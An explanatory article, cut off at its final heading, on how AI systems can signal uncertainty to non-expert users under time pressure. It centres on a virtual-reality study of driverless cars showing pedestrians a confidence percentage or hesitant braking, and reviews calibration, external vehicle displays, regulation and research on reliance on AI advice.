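# Explaining AI uncertainty to non-expert users under time pressure: clarity, visibility and intuitiveness as evaluation criteria

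## What an AI uncertainty signal is and who has to read it

An AI uncertainty signal is anything an AI system shows, says or does that tells a person how sure the system is. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb of a dark street with no traffic lights or marked crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and a screen on its front shows "Pedestrian Detected" with "20%" beside it. The pedestrian has a few seconds to notice the figure, work out what it measures and decide whether to step into the road. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 26 people in roughly this position in virtual reality and had them rate the signal for visibility, clarity and intuitiveness.

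Interest in such signals grew out of research on transparency. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) observed that researchers had mostly equated transparency with explainability, or giving reasons for a model's behaviour. They argued that reasons alone may not let people judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task, so developers should also estimate and communicate its uncertainty. They added that the estimate has to be sound and that people have to be able to understand it. The second condition is still hard to meet. In *CURE2026*, the outline of a research workshop on the subject, Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) reported that lay users can struggle with probabilities and uncertainty displays, and that the field has no agreed guidelines.

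### From noisy input to a confidence level

A driverless car has to infer from its sensors what is in front of it and what that thing will do next. Some of its uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) lists sensor noise, blur and occlusion, where one object hides another. Darkness at the kerb also adds to it. More training data of the same kind will not remove this uncertainty, though a better sensor might. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the limits of the model, which may have an unsuitable structure or have learned from too few examples like the present scene. A person pushing a loaded handcart adds to it if such people are rare in the training data, and it shrinks when developers collect the missing examples. The pedestrian who sees "20%" cannot tell which kind of uncertainty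 produced it.

A typical classification model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it gives 0.9 to "this person will cross" and 0.1 to "this person will wait", its answer is "will cross" and its confidence level is 90%. Uncertainty rises as the confidence level falls.

Probabilities from a single model mostly reflect noise in the data and can miss gaps in what the model has learned. One remedy, called ensembling, is to train several models in different ways and compare their answers. If five models put the chance of crossing at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.66, and their disagreement is a sign that the prediction is uncertain. Bhatt and colleagues counted ensembling among the best methods available for neural networks, but also among the most computationally demanding, because every model has to run each time.

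The car can use these estimates without showing them to anyone. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two simulated driving systems. They found that the one that passed uncertainty from perception on to planning coped better with complex traffic scenarios. Displaying a confidence level to people outside the car is a separate design decision.

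### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system reports 90% confidence in each of 100 cases, it should be right in about 90 of them. A system that is right in only 70 is overconfident, and one that is right in 99 is underconfident.

A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups by confidence level, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

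ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and makes 300 at 60% and gets 180 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

A system can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30 of every 100 people who stand at a kerb then cross, a system that reports a 30% chance of crossing for each of them is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish the people who will cross from those who won't. Bhatt and colleagues therefore recommended measuring accuracy as well as calibration.

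Engineers can correct a badly calibrated model after training. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) mentions several techniques, including histogram binning, which replaces a raw score with the success rate of earlier predictions that had similar scores. These corrections do not fix deeper problems. According to *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that pool their sensor data, a model's confidence often fails to reflect how reliable the shared evidence is. Because calibration can be judged only over many cases, a pedestrian who sees a car once cannot check any of this.

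### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is used only to communicate confidence. Examples include the percentage on the car's screen, bars, icons and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". An implicit signal is behaviour that conveys confidence while also serving another purpose. For example, a car that brakes, creeps forward and brakes again is controlling its speed, but an onlooker may also read the movement as hesitation.

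Explicit signals can state quantities, but *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a study of robot motion, points out that they require people to attend to an additional display or interpret statistical terms. Hesitation, by contrast, is already familiar to people. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents recordings of hesitant movement performed by dancers, describes how people use hesitation to negotiate right of way, show that they are unsure or soften a commitment. This range of uses makes hesitation ambiguous, because the meaning of a pause depends on the body that makes it and on the setting.

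*Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a robot's own uncertainty, its ability to express that uncertainty, and the person's ability to understand what it expresses. This distinction helps locate failures. For example, a robot may estimate its uncertainty well and slow down accordingly, but the person watching may mistake the slowness for politeness.

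Many of the lights and symbols on driverless cars are not uncertainty signals. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes a roof display with one symbol for yielding to pedestrians and another for a person crossing the road. In October 2026 the US road-safety regulator drafted a rule on cyan lamps for self-driving cars. Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, presented the lamps as a way to make it obvious when a robot is driving, and Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, explained that they would be optional. A pedestrian could learn from these devices what the car is doing or whether a person is driving it, but not how sure the system is.

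Telling people that a system is unsure also differs from telling them why. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference with 208 non-experts who judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone saw a confidence level. One group also read an explanation of which parts of the evidence had raised or lowered that confidence, a second read a justification of the verdict, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and confidence level. Participants rated the explanations of uncertainty more helpful than the restatement (3.80 against 3.32 on a five-point scale), but followed the system about equally often (52% of the time against 54%). All participants could open the underlying evidence, which may have made up for a missing explanation. They also had up to five minutes per claim, whereas someone at the kerb has almost no time to read a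 paragraph of reasons.

### Who has to read the signal

A lay user is someone who has no training in AI or statistics and has not been taught to read the particular signal. Even a plain percentage can be hard for such a reader to understand. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey that Galesic and Garcia-Retamero conducted in Germany and the United States in 2010, in which 20% of participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the biggest risk of getting a disease.

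Lay users also differ in their circumstances. A chatbot user has chosen the system, can become familiar with it and can check other sources before acting. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they check answers some of the time. In a related experiment, the researchers had 5,151 people study a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds before rating it.

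A passenger in a driverless car has also chosen the service, and can look at its screen throughout the ride. Google Design's *trusting driverless cars* describes a Waymo display that reassures riders that they are in the right car and that the car has their destination. Luo and colleagues note that some in-car displays also show whether the system has recognised an object as a dog or a deer, or only as an unidentified white dot.

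The pedestrian did not choose to use the car and may never have seen one like it before. A car that brakes gently from 30 km/h, at 1.7 metres per second squared, stops in about five seconds, and the pedestrian has to notice the signal, read it and decide what to do in that time. This is a time limit, whereas time pressure is the strain a person may feel because of it. A signal that suits a chatbot or a passenger's screen may therefore fail for a pedestrian.

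### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking a system's advice or walking in front of a car because its display indicates that it will stop. People's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students, found low trust in AI together with heavy reliance on it. One student called AI terrible at maths but had no other help at two in the morning.

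Appropriate reliance means following the system when that is the better choice and not otherwise. A pedestrian over-relies on a signal if they step out because of it and the car then fails to stop. They under-rely if they stay on the kerb when the car is correctly signalling that it will yield, which usually causes a short delay. Crossing does not by itself show that the pedestrian relied on the signal, since they may have ignored the screen and watched the car slow down.

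Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A signal that makes people trust a car more is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before.

### How to read the statistics

Much of the evidence on uncertainty signals comes from ratings. On a seven-point scale, participants pick a number from 1 to 7, where 1 might mean "not intuitive at all" and 7 "very intuitive". In a within-subject design, every participant tries every version of a signal, and researchers compare each person's ratings across versions. This needs fewer participants than giving each group a different version, but seeing one version can affect how a participant interprets the next, so researchers vary the order.

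A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all the other conditions. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants followed the AI system 63% of the time when its confidence was high and 47% when it was low, which is a main effect of confidence level. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. The gap between high and low confidence was about 12 percentage points among people who read explanations of uncertainty and about 21 among those who saw only the restated verdict and number. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, so it is not good evidence of an interaction; chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Researchers usually call a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

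A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 on a five-point scale and answers with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. With about 4,000 people in the comparison, even this gap was statistically significant. Cohen's d measures the size of an effect by dividing the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. The spread here was about 0.9, so d was roughly 0.16. Once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, their trust in correct and incorrect answers differed by a d of 1.9. Partial eta squared measures the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.007 for the confidence signal and 0.485 for the revealed correctness of the answer.

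### Three criteria and an open question

Visibility is whether the person notices the signal in time. Clarity is whether the person understands from the signal what it refers to and how uncertain the system is. Intuitiveness is whether the person interprets the signal correctly using what they already know, without instruction or noticeable effort.

Visibility, clarity and intuitiveness all concern how well a person notices and understands the signal. They do not cover whether the confidence level was right or what the person does after reading it. A pedestrian could spot a bright "90%" at once, understand it easily and step out in front of a car that is right only 60% of the time when it shows that figure. It is therefore an open question whether good scores on these criteria show that a signal works, meaning that people cross when the car will stop and wait when it will not.

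## The pedestrian-crossing experiment that rated all three criteria

Before 2025, research on showing a vehicle's uncertainty to people had concentrated on drivers and passengers. Luo and colleagues describe their experiment as the first on how a driverless car can communicate its uncertainty to pedestrians. They ran it partly because earlier studies had found that people can rely too heavily on external displays, which are screens, lights or projections on a vehicle for people outside it. A display that shows only that a car is yielding doesn't show that the car may have misjudged the scene. Luo and colleagues wanted to find out how a car could also show its uncertainty, and how this would affect pedestrians' trust, sense of safety and experience of the encounter.

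### The street, the car and the participants

The 26 participants (15 women and 11 men) were aged 18 to 34, with an average age of 25. The researchers recruited them through university notice boards and social media. Participants wore a headset that showed a life-size two-lane street. Their task was to cross it to a bus station on the other side by walking through an indoor space of 6 by 11 metres. The street had no traffic lights or marked crossing, and pedestrians did not have right of way. Luo and colleagues set the scene at night to make it believable that the car's sensor readings might be uncertain.

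A car with no visible driver approached from the right and began to brake 35 metres away. It stopped in every trial, but participants did not know it always would, and in a practice session they had seen a car drive on without slowing down. The researchers made the car stop every time so that differences in ratings would come from the signals, although this limits what the experiment can show about crossing decisions. They also argued that a cautious car would stop even if it was unsure what the pedestrian meant to do.

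The published speeds do not quite agree. The paper gives the car's initial speed as 30 km/h, but its account of the motion patterns starts at 11 metres per second, which is about 40 km/h. The higher speed fits the braking distance better. At a steady deceleration of 1.7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 11 metres per second is

11² / (2 × 1.7) ≈ 36 metres,

whereas a car travelling at 30 km/h would stop in about 20 metres. Either way, participants had only a few seconds to read a signal while the car was braking.

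### The four signals

The experiment varied the communication approach (a percentage on a display or a pattern of motion) and the confidence level (high or low). Every participant experienced all four combinations, in an order balanced across the group.

In the display conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either "90%" or "20%". The text was cyan, which the researchers considered a neutral colour for external displays. They also considered a confidence bar, but decided among themselves that a percentage would be more direct and familiar, because a bar can be ambiguous without reference points. They avoided 0% and 100%, which might have suggested failure or false certainty. The percentages did not come from a working model, and they stayed the same while the car approached and braked smoothly.

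In the motion conditions, the car slowed down, sped up and then stopped. This pattern drew on earlier research in which robot arms paused or moved unevenly to suggest hesitation. To signal high confidence, the car slowed from 11 to 4 metres per second and sped up gently to 6 before stopping. To signal low confidence, it slowed sharply to 2 and sped up more abruptly to 7. Both patterns therefore contained some hesitation, and no motion condition had a confident car simply brake to a stop.

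In all four conditions, the car also projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped to give way. Luo and colleagues borrowed the design from the Mercedes-Benz F 015 concept car because participants in an earlier study had found it familiar and liked it. A participant could have waited for the green crossing and paid little attention to the percentage or the braking.

This design makes the comparison between display and motion hard to interpret. The cars that showed a percentage also showed a written message and braked smoothly, while the cars without one braked unevenly. Participants who preferred the display may have liked the number, the words, the smoother braking or some combination. The experiment also had no condition in which a car braked smoothly and projected the crossing without indicating its uncertainty. It can therefore compare two ways of communicating uncertainty,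 but it cannot show whether either is better than leaving it out.

### The questions

The researchers did not explain the signals beforehand. After each condition, participants took off the headset and answered questions on seven-point scales. Luo and colleagues chose visibility, clarity and intuitiveness because pedestrians have to decide in real time, so a signal has to stand out and be easy to interpret. They wrote one question for each criterion:

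- **Visibility.** In the display conditions, the question was "How clearly did you notice the information displayed on the vehicle?" In the motion conditions, it was how far participants had noticed "anything special about the vehicle's deceleration". The difference in wording complicates any comparison between the two.
- **Clarity.** Participants completed the sentence "The information suggested that the vehicle was..." on a scale from "Very uncertain" to "Very certain". A high score means that the car seemed sure of itself, which is different from the signal being clear, so "perceived certainty" is a better name for this rating.
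- **Intuitiveness.** Participants completed "The information was..." on a scale from "Not intuitive at all" to "Very intuitive".

Three further measures covered perceived safety, trust and user experience across the whole encounter. For perceived safety, participants rated whether the car's communication made the encounter safe, how easily they could make out its signals and how dangerous the crossing felt. They also completed the Trust in Automation Scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) and the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ), a standard form with six scales: attractiveness, perspicuity (how easy something is to understand), efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. Each participant gave a ten-minute interview at the end.

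### Ratings

Luo and colleagues analysed the ratings with repeated-measures analysis of variance, a method for comparing the same people's answers under different conditions. It produces an F value, which compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left over. A larger F is harder to put down to chance. With 26 participants and two versions of each factor, partial eta squared follows directly from F:

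partial η² = F / (F + 25)

For the effect of communication approach on visibility, F was 25.66, so partial eta squared was 25.66 / 50.66, or about .51.

| Rating | Display or motion | High or low confidence | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | F = 25.66, p < .001, η² = .51 | F = 0.42, p = .522 | Not significant |
| Perceived certainty | F = 24.00, p < .001, η² = .49 | F = 9.94, p = .004, η² = .28 | Not significant |
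| Intuitiveness | F = 11.17, p = .003, η² = .31 | F = 4.00, p = .056 | F = 12.07, p = .002, η² = .33 |
| Perceived safety | F = 21.44, p < .001, η² = .46 | F = 19.80, p < .001, η² = .44 | Not significant |
| Trust | F = 13.90, p = .001, η² = .36 | F = 11.00, p = .003, η² = .31 | Not significant |
| User experience | F = 10.89, p = .003, η² = .30 | F = 16.97, p < .001, η² = .40 | Not significant |

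In the table, η² stands for partial eta squared, and a p below .05 counts as significant.

The display scored higher than the motion on all six ratings, and the effects were large. For visibility, where partial eta squared was .51, the average gap between a participant's ratings of the display and the motion was about as large as the typical spread of those gaps across participants. The .51 does not mean that the choice of signal explained half of all the differences in visibility ratings, because the calculation leaves out stable differences between people, such as a tendency to give high scores.

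Confidence level had no significant effect on visibility, which is unsurprising because "20%" is as easy to see as "90%". In the high-confidence conditions, participants perceived the car as more certain, felt safer, trusted the car more and rated the experience more highly.

Intuitiveness was the only rating with a significant interaction. Participants found the low-confidence motion less intuitive than the high-confidence motion, but rated the two percentages about equally. The display's advantage was therefore greater at low confidence, when a pedestrian would most need to understand the signal. Luo and colleagues suggested that people misread the irregular braking because cars don't normally move that way.

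Surprisingly, participants on average rated the car as more certain with the display than with the motion, even when the display showed 20%. The researchers thought smooth braking might explain this. If they are right, participants judged the car's confidence partly from how it drove, even when they could see an explicit figure.

Luo and colleagues contrasted their results with two studies of other robots. Schömbs and colleagues (2024) found that people's trust in a robot arm stayed high regardless of how it expressed uncertainty or how confident it was. Cumbal and colleagues (2025) found that showing a delivery robot's confidence made it seem more predictable but had little effect on most other ratings. Luo and colleagues proposed that the signal matters more at a road crossing because the stakes are higher. The uneven braking is another possible explanation, since pedestrians may lose trust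 in a car that speeds up towards them, whatever the movement is meant to express.

### Interviews

In the interviews, seven participants took the display to mean confidence or certainty, and six thought it showed how accurately the car had detected them. Four took the percentage for the car's battery level, and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. Mistaking it for battery level is understandable, since phones and electric cars show charge as a percentage, but it shows that a familiar format can suggest the wrong meaning.

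Seven participants understood the display as confidence, and the same number understood the motion as uncertainty or hesitation. Others thought the car had a system error (three), was changing its mind (three) or was confused (two). In the interviews, the display therefore had a smaller advantage in comprehension than the intuitiveness ratings might suggest. These numbers are a rough guide, because the researchers counted remarks in open conversation and did not give a comprehension test.

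Some participants found the text easier to see than changes in speed, which were hard to judge at night. Others found the screen harder to read as the car drew closer, because they saw it from an increasingly sharp angle.

Nineteen participants preferred the display and seven preferred the motion. Those who chose the display described it as clearer, more straightforward or more efficient, and some considered the motion ambiguous, hard to notice or dangerous. Two of those who chose the motion said it was more noticeable.

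Participants were more divided on whether a car should communicate its uncertainty at all. Twelve said it made them feel safer, ten said it made them feel less safe, and four said they would feel safer only if the car's confidence was high. One would cross at 90% confidence and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. On trust, twelve said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one of them took this as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less, and four said they would trust it more only at high confidence.

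Fifteen participants thought communicating uncertainty was beneficial, some because they believed pedestrians had a right to know. Eight thought it was unnecessary. They worried that it might alarm people or overwhelm them with information, and one objected, "All I need to know is whether I can cross." Participants who preferred the display were choosing between two signals, and some of them may have wanted neither.

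### Limits of the experiment

Luo and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and consisted mostly of students and young professionals. It included no children or older adults, whose eyesight, walking speed and familiarity with screens may differ. Virtual reality also leaves out much of a real street's complexity. Because every condition included the green crossing, the researchers could not tell how the signals would work with other external displays.

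The fixed percentage was another simplification. A real car's confidence would change as the pedestrian moved, hesitated or looked up, and a changing number might be more informative but harder to read. The researchers also noted that not every car will have room for a suitable screen, and suggested that augmented-reality glasses might one day show the information instead. They proposed testing a combination of display and motion, which might help groups such as children. Each participant encountered each signal only once, so the experiment could not show whether people learn to interpret the signals over time or start to ignore them.

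### External displays in 2026

The experiment used a common kind of external display to convey an unusual message. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, mostly on displays that communicate a vehicle's state or intentions. Tran had also worked on the crossing experiment. The most common designs in the review used lights (163 studies) or screens (153), while 37 used projections. Pedestrians were by far the most studied road users, but only 13 studies examined conditions that affect visibility, such as darkness, and only three examined mental states such as time pressure.

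A few earlier displays came close to communicating uncertainty. Luo and colleagues mention one that projected a green crossing when the car was confident it was safe to cross and a red one when pedestrians should take care. They also describe a design by Faas and colleagues (2021) with separate signals for automated driving and for the intention to yield. If the yielding signal did not appear, pedestrians could infer that something was wrong. Luo and colleagues went further by showing a degree of confidence.

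Researchers broadly agree that external displays should be simple and describe the vehicle instead of instructing the pedestrian. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), an eye-tracking study in virtual reality, gives "Braking" as an example of a description and "Walk" as an instruction. Instructions can be dangerous when several people are present, because a message right for one may be wrong for another. "Pedestrian Detected" is a description, although it does not identify which pedestrian the car has detected. A green crossing is closer to an instruction, and also closer to what was requested by the participant who only wanted to know whether to cross.

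There is less agreement on whether cars need external displays. Critics argue that pedestrians already judge cars mainly by their motion, and that displays compete for limited attention and encourage over-reliance. Supporters respond that displays can make up for the loss of eye contact with a driver, correct misreadings of a car's motion and communicate things that motion cannot. According to *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, many studies have found that displays reduce pedestrians' uncertainty and help them cross more efficiently, but a display can add confusion if people misunderstand it or if the car's motion is already clear enough. Tran and colleagues note that virtual-reality studies tend to produce clear, positive results, whereas trials with physical prototypes produce more mixed results. This is a reason for caution about the large effects in the crossing experiment.

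Displays on real cars vary much less than those in research. Waymo introduced lit roof domes in 2020 to help riders find their car, and by 2023 had added its pedestrian symbols and messages that warn cyclists about opening doors. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators, while Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's motion. Navya and Drive.ai have experimented with text and symbols. Tran and colleagues do not describe any of these vehicles as displaying a confidence level.

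Tran and colleagues point out that a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols in road projections, so the green crossing in the experiment would not comply. Much of the current regulatory work concerns marker lamps, the cyan or turquoise lights that show that a car is driving itself. The US road-safety regulator's draft rule would permit four to eight per vehicle, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). The regulator has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the evidence insufficient to require the lamps.

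By contrast, China's industry ministry has reportedly ordered carmakers to stop fitting turquoise lamps to passenger cars because the national standard permits only white, yellow, amber and red exterior lights (Carscoops, *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal*, 2026). Road users had also complained that the lamps were too bright and that some were at eye level, where they could distract drivers. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft United Nations regulation from GTB, an international group of lighting experts, sets requirements for blue-green lamps on vehicles that have them but leaves open whether countries may prohibit them.

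These lamps could not easily signal uncertainty as well. Under the US draft they would shine steadily and switch on and off together, and UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal for the United Nations rules, would rule out flashing and any change in brightness except dimming at night. Such a lamp could not show confidence falling from 90% to 20%. If cyan becomes the standard colour for automated driving, a confidence display in cyan text, like the one in the experiment, would also share its colour with a signal that means something else.

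## What time pressure does to reading an uncertainty signal

Participants in the crossing experiment had only seconds to read each signal, but they answered questions about it afterwards, with the headset off and no deadline. Luo and colleagues did not vary the time available or ask whether anyone felt rushed. Evidence on the effects of time pressure therefore has to come from other experiments, mostly on maps and AI advice.

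### Time limits, time pressure, stakes and attention

Korporaal and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, follow earlier research in holding that a time limit creates time pressure only if it makes people feel stressed.

The same time limit can affect people differently. In *Testing the Test* (2024), domain experts had 25 seconds to answer each question in a chart-reading test, which all of them said was too short. One described losing focus and checking the clock, but some found that the pressure helped them concentrate. Felt pressure can also change without a matching change in performance. In *Counting the Wait* (2026), a study of delays built into a computer task, participants felt less time pressure with 60-second delays than with 10-second ones, but their performance did not follow the same pattern.

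High stakes differ from time pressure because they concern the consequences of a mistake. A pedestrian in virtual reality can have as much time as one on a real street, with no risk of injury. Divided attention means doing more than one thing at once. A pedestrian texting at the kerb has as much time as anyone else, but less attention for the car. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) asked people to read a colour map while they watched a stream of phone messages and "liked" every message that mentioned a pet.

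### How long the pedestrian has

A car that slows at a constant rate takes its initial speed divided by its deceleration to stop. The cars with a display slowed at 1.7 metres per second squared, and the two initial speeds in the paper give different times:

From 11 metres per second: 11 / 1.7 ≈ 6.5 seconds

From 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second): 8.3 / 1.7 ≈ 4.9 seconds

The percentage appeared when the car began to brake, so it could help pedestrians only in the seconds before the car stopped. Then the green crossing appeared, and they could see for themselves that the car was giving way.

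Luo and colleagues did not time how long pedestrians took to notice the signal, read it, decide and step out. As a rough estimate, noticing might take one second and reading two. Participants in the colour-map experiment took about two seconds to answer correctly with no time limit, but they had practised and were sitting at a screen. After those three seconds, a pedestrian would have 3.5 seconds left to decide and step out at the higher car speed and 1.9 at the lower. The faster car would then be about 10 metres from its stopping point and still moving at 21 km/h.

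A pedestrian has less time to read the display if the car fails to brake, which is when a warning matters most. At a steady 11 metres per second, the car would cover the 35 metres to the pedestrian in 3.2 seconds, and at 30 km/h it would take 4.2 seconds. Someone who needed three seconds to notice and read the display would have almost no time left at the higher speed. A partial reading is more worrying than running out of time, because a person who is still reading can stay on the kerb. For example, a hurried pedestrian might take in "Pedestrian Detected" and step out before reading "20%".

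The motion signal takes more of the available time than a percentage, which is complete as soon as it appears. A pedestrian cannot recognise the uneven braking until the car has slowed down and sped up again.

### Choosing a landing site in 25 seconds

Korporaal and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to test uncertainty displays both with and without a time limit. They asked 34 people to imagine they were helicopter pilots on a mountain rescue. Each map showed six possible landing sites, with colours for the steepness of the ground. Participants had to avoid steep slopes, cables and ski lifts, and choose the suitable site closest to the injured person. On half of the maps, black dots marked areas where the slope figures were especially uncertain. Participants had no special background, but they first read an explanation of this uncertainty, which a pedestrian would not get.

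Half of the participants had no time limit. The other half saw a countdown from 25 seconds. To set this limit, the researchers used a method from Ordóñez and Benson (1997), which takes the average time that people need without a limit and subtracts one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary. Eleven people in a pilot study took 34.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8:

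34.8 − 8.8 = 26.0 seconds

The researchers rounded this down to 25. If decision times follow a bell curve, about 84% of people would normally take longer than such a limit, so most have to hurry. At the crossing, the car's braking sets the limit. To judge how strict 4.9 or 6.5 seconds is, researchers would first have to measure how long people take to read the display and decide without time pressure.

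Participants chose an acceptable landing site 89% of the time, and Korporaal and colleagues found that neither the time limit nor the uncertainty markings significantly affected accuracy. This is weak evidence that the limit did no harm. The data were reasonably compatible with effects ranging from a 70% cut in the odds of a correct choice to a doubling of them (95% confidence interval). The analysis also left out the 28 decisions (10%) that participants in the time-limited group did not make before the countdown ended. Every member of that group ran out of time at least once. If they were right in about 89% of the decisions they did make, counting the timeouts as failures would lower their success rate to roughly 80%.

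The uncertainty markings did change which acceptable site people chose. Some maps offered a choice between a nearby site on a moderate slope and a more distant site on gentler ground. The odds of choosing the gentler site were 3.9 times as high with the markings. If people chose that site half the time without the markings, for instance, they would choose it about 80% of the time with them. The shift was similar with and without the time limit.

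Korporaal and colleagues interpreted the shift as loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a possible loss than to an equal gain. It may also have been a sensible response to the warning. They calculated that an uncertain site on a moderate slope had about a two-in-three chance of being suitable, whereas the gentler site was certain to be suitable.

The time limit had a clearer effect on how long people studied the markings. On average, participants took 2.19 seconds longer over maps that had them. The published regression figures imply that the increase was about 4.2 seconds in the group without a limit and 0.2 seconds in the group with one. Eye tracking showed that people without a limit spent much of the extra time looking at the map and the slope legend, but this did not make them more accurate.

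Participants also completed a questionnaire about worry, distress and engagement before and after the task, and it detected no added strain from the time limit. By their own definition, the researchers therefore showed the effects of a time limit but did not establish that anyone was under time pressure. They thought participants probably did not feel stressed, although the questionnaire may have missed some strain, especially with only 17 people in each group. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that people who have had the markings explained to them can still act on them within 25 seconds. It is weak evidence about people who feel rushed, or about a limit a quarter as long.

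A stricter time limit could well have changed the result. Korporaal and colleagues describe an earlier landing-site experiment by Wilkening and Fabrikant (2011) in which participants did best under medium time pressure, somewhat less well under low pressure and worst under high pressure.

### Relying on AI advice in a hurry

An uncertainty signal is meant to help people decide how far to rely on a system, and time pressure can affect reliance directly. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). Online participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while others answered first and could then revise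 their answer.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red at zero, but they could still answer. The researchers measured over-reliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best. Accuracy in the table is an average score, with half a point for the second-best medicine.

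| Type of help | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer and timer | Accuracy, no timer and timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76 and 41 | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| Own answer first | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79 and 55 | 0.79 and 0.76 |
| No AI | – | – | 86 and 44 | 0.66 and 0.51 |

Without a timer, seeing the advice first made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or over-reliance. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were faster and over-relied on it more. This did not make them much less accurate, because the AI was usually right and following it saved time. People without any AI help lost far more accuracy.

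Swaroop and colleagues had found a weaker effect in an earlier experiment where the same people worked both with and without a timer. Once participants had experienced the timer, they kept working quickly after it disappeared. A researcher who tests a signal on the same people with and without a time limit could therefore underestimate the limit's effect.

Experts can also lean more heavily on AI when time is short. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimates in view. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers calculated the weight that each expert gave to the AI as

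weight = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the expert's unaided estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 40% would have given the AI a weight of 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

The countdown did not make experts more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one after seeing bad advice. This happened in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%, both with and without the countdown. But in those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, so people without training might rely on it more, but an experiment on pathologists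 cannot establish that.

*Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust". Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, which seems fairer. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which people answered before seeing AI advice, and giving them less time to revise usually reduced their reliance on the AI. One explanation that fits both results is that hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from their own judgment. A pedestrian who has judged the car by its movement before noticing the screen might likewise ignore the percentage.

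The results from Swaroop and colleagues and from Rosbach and colleagues suggest how hurried people may use a recommendation. Neither team varied a displayed confidence level, so their results don't show whether a low one would make hurried people more careful.

### Whether uncertainty displays slow people down

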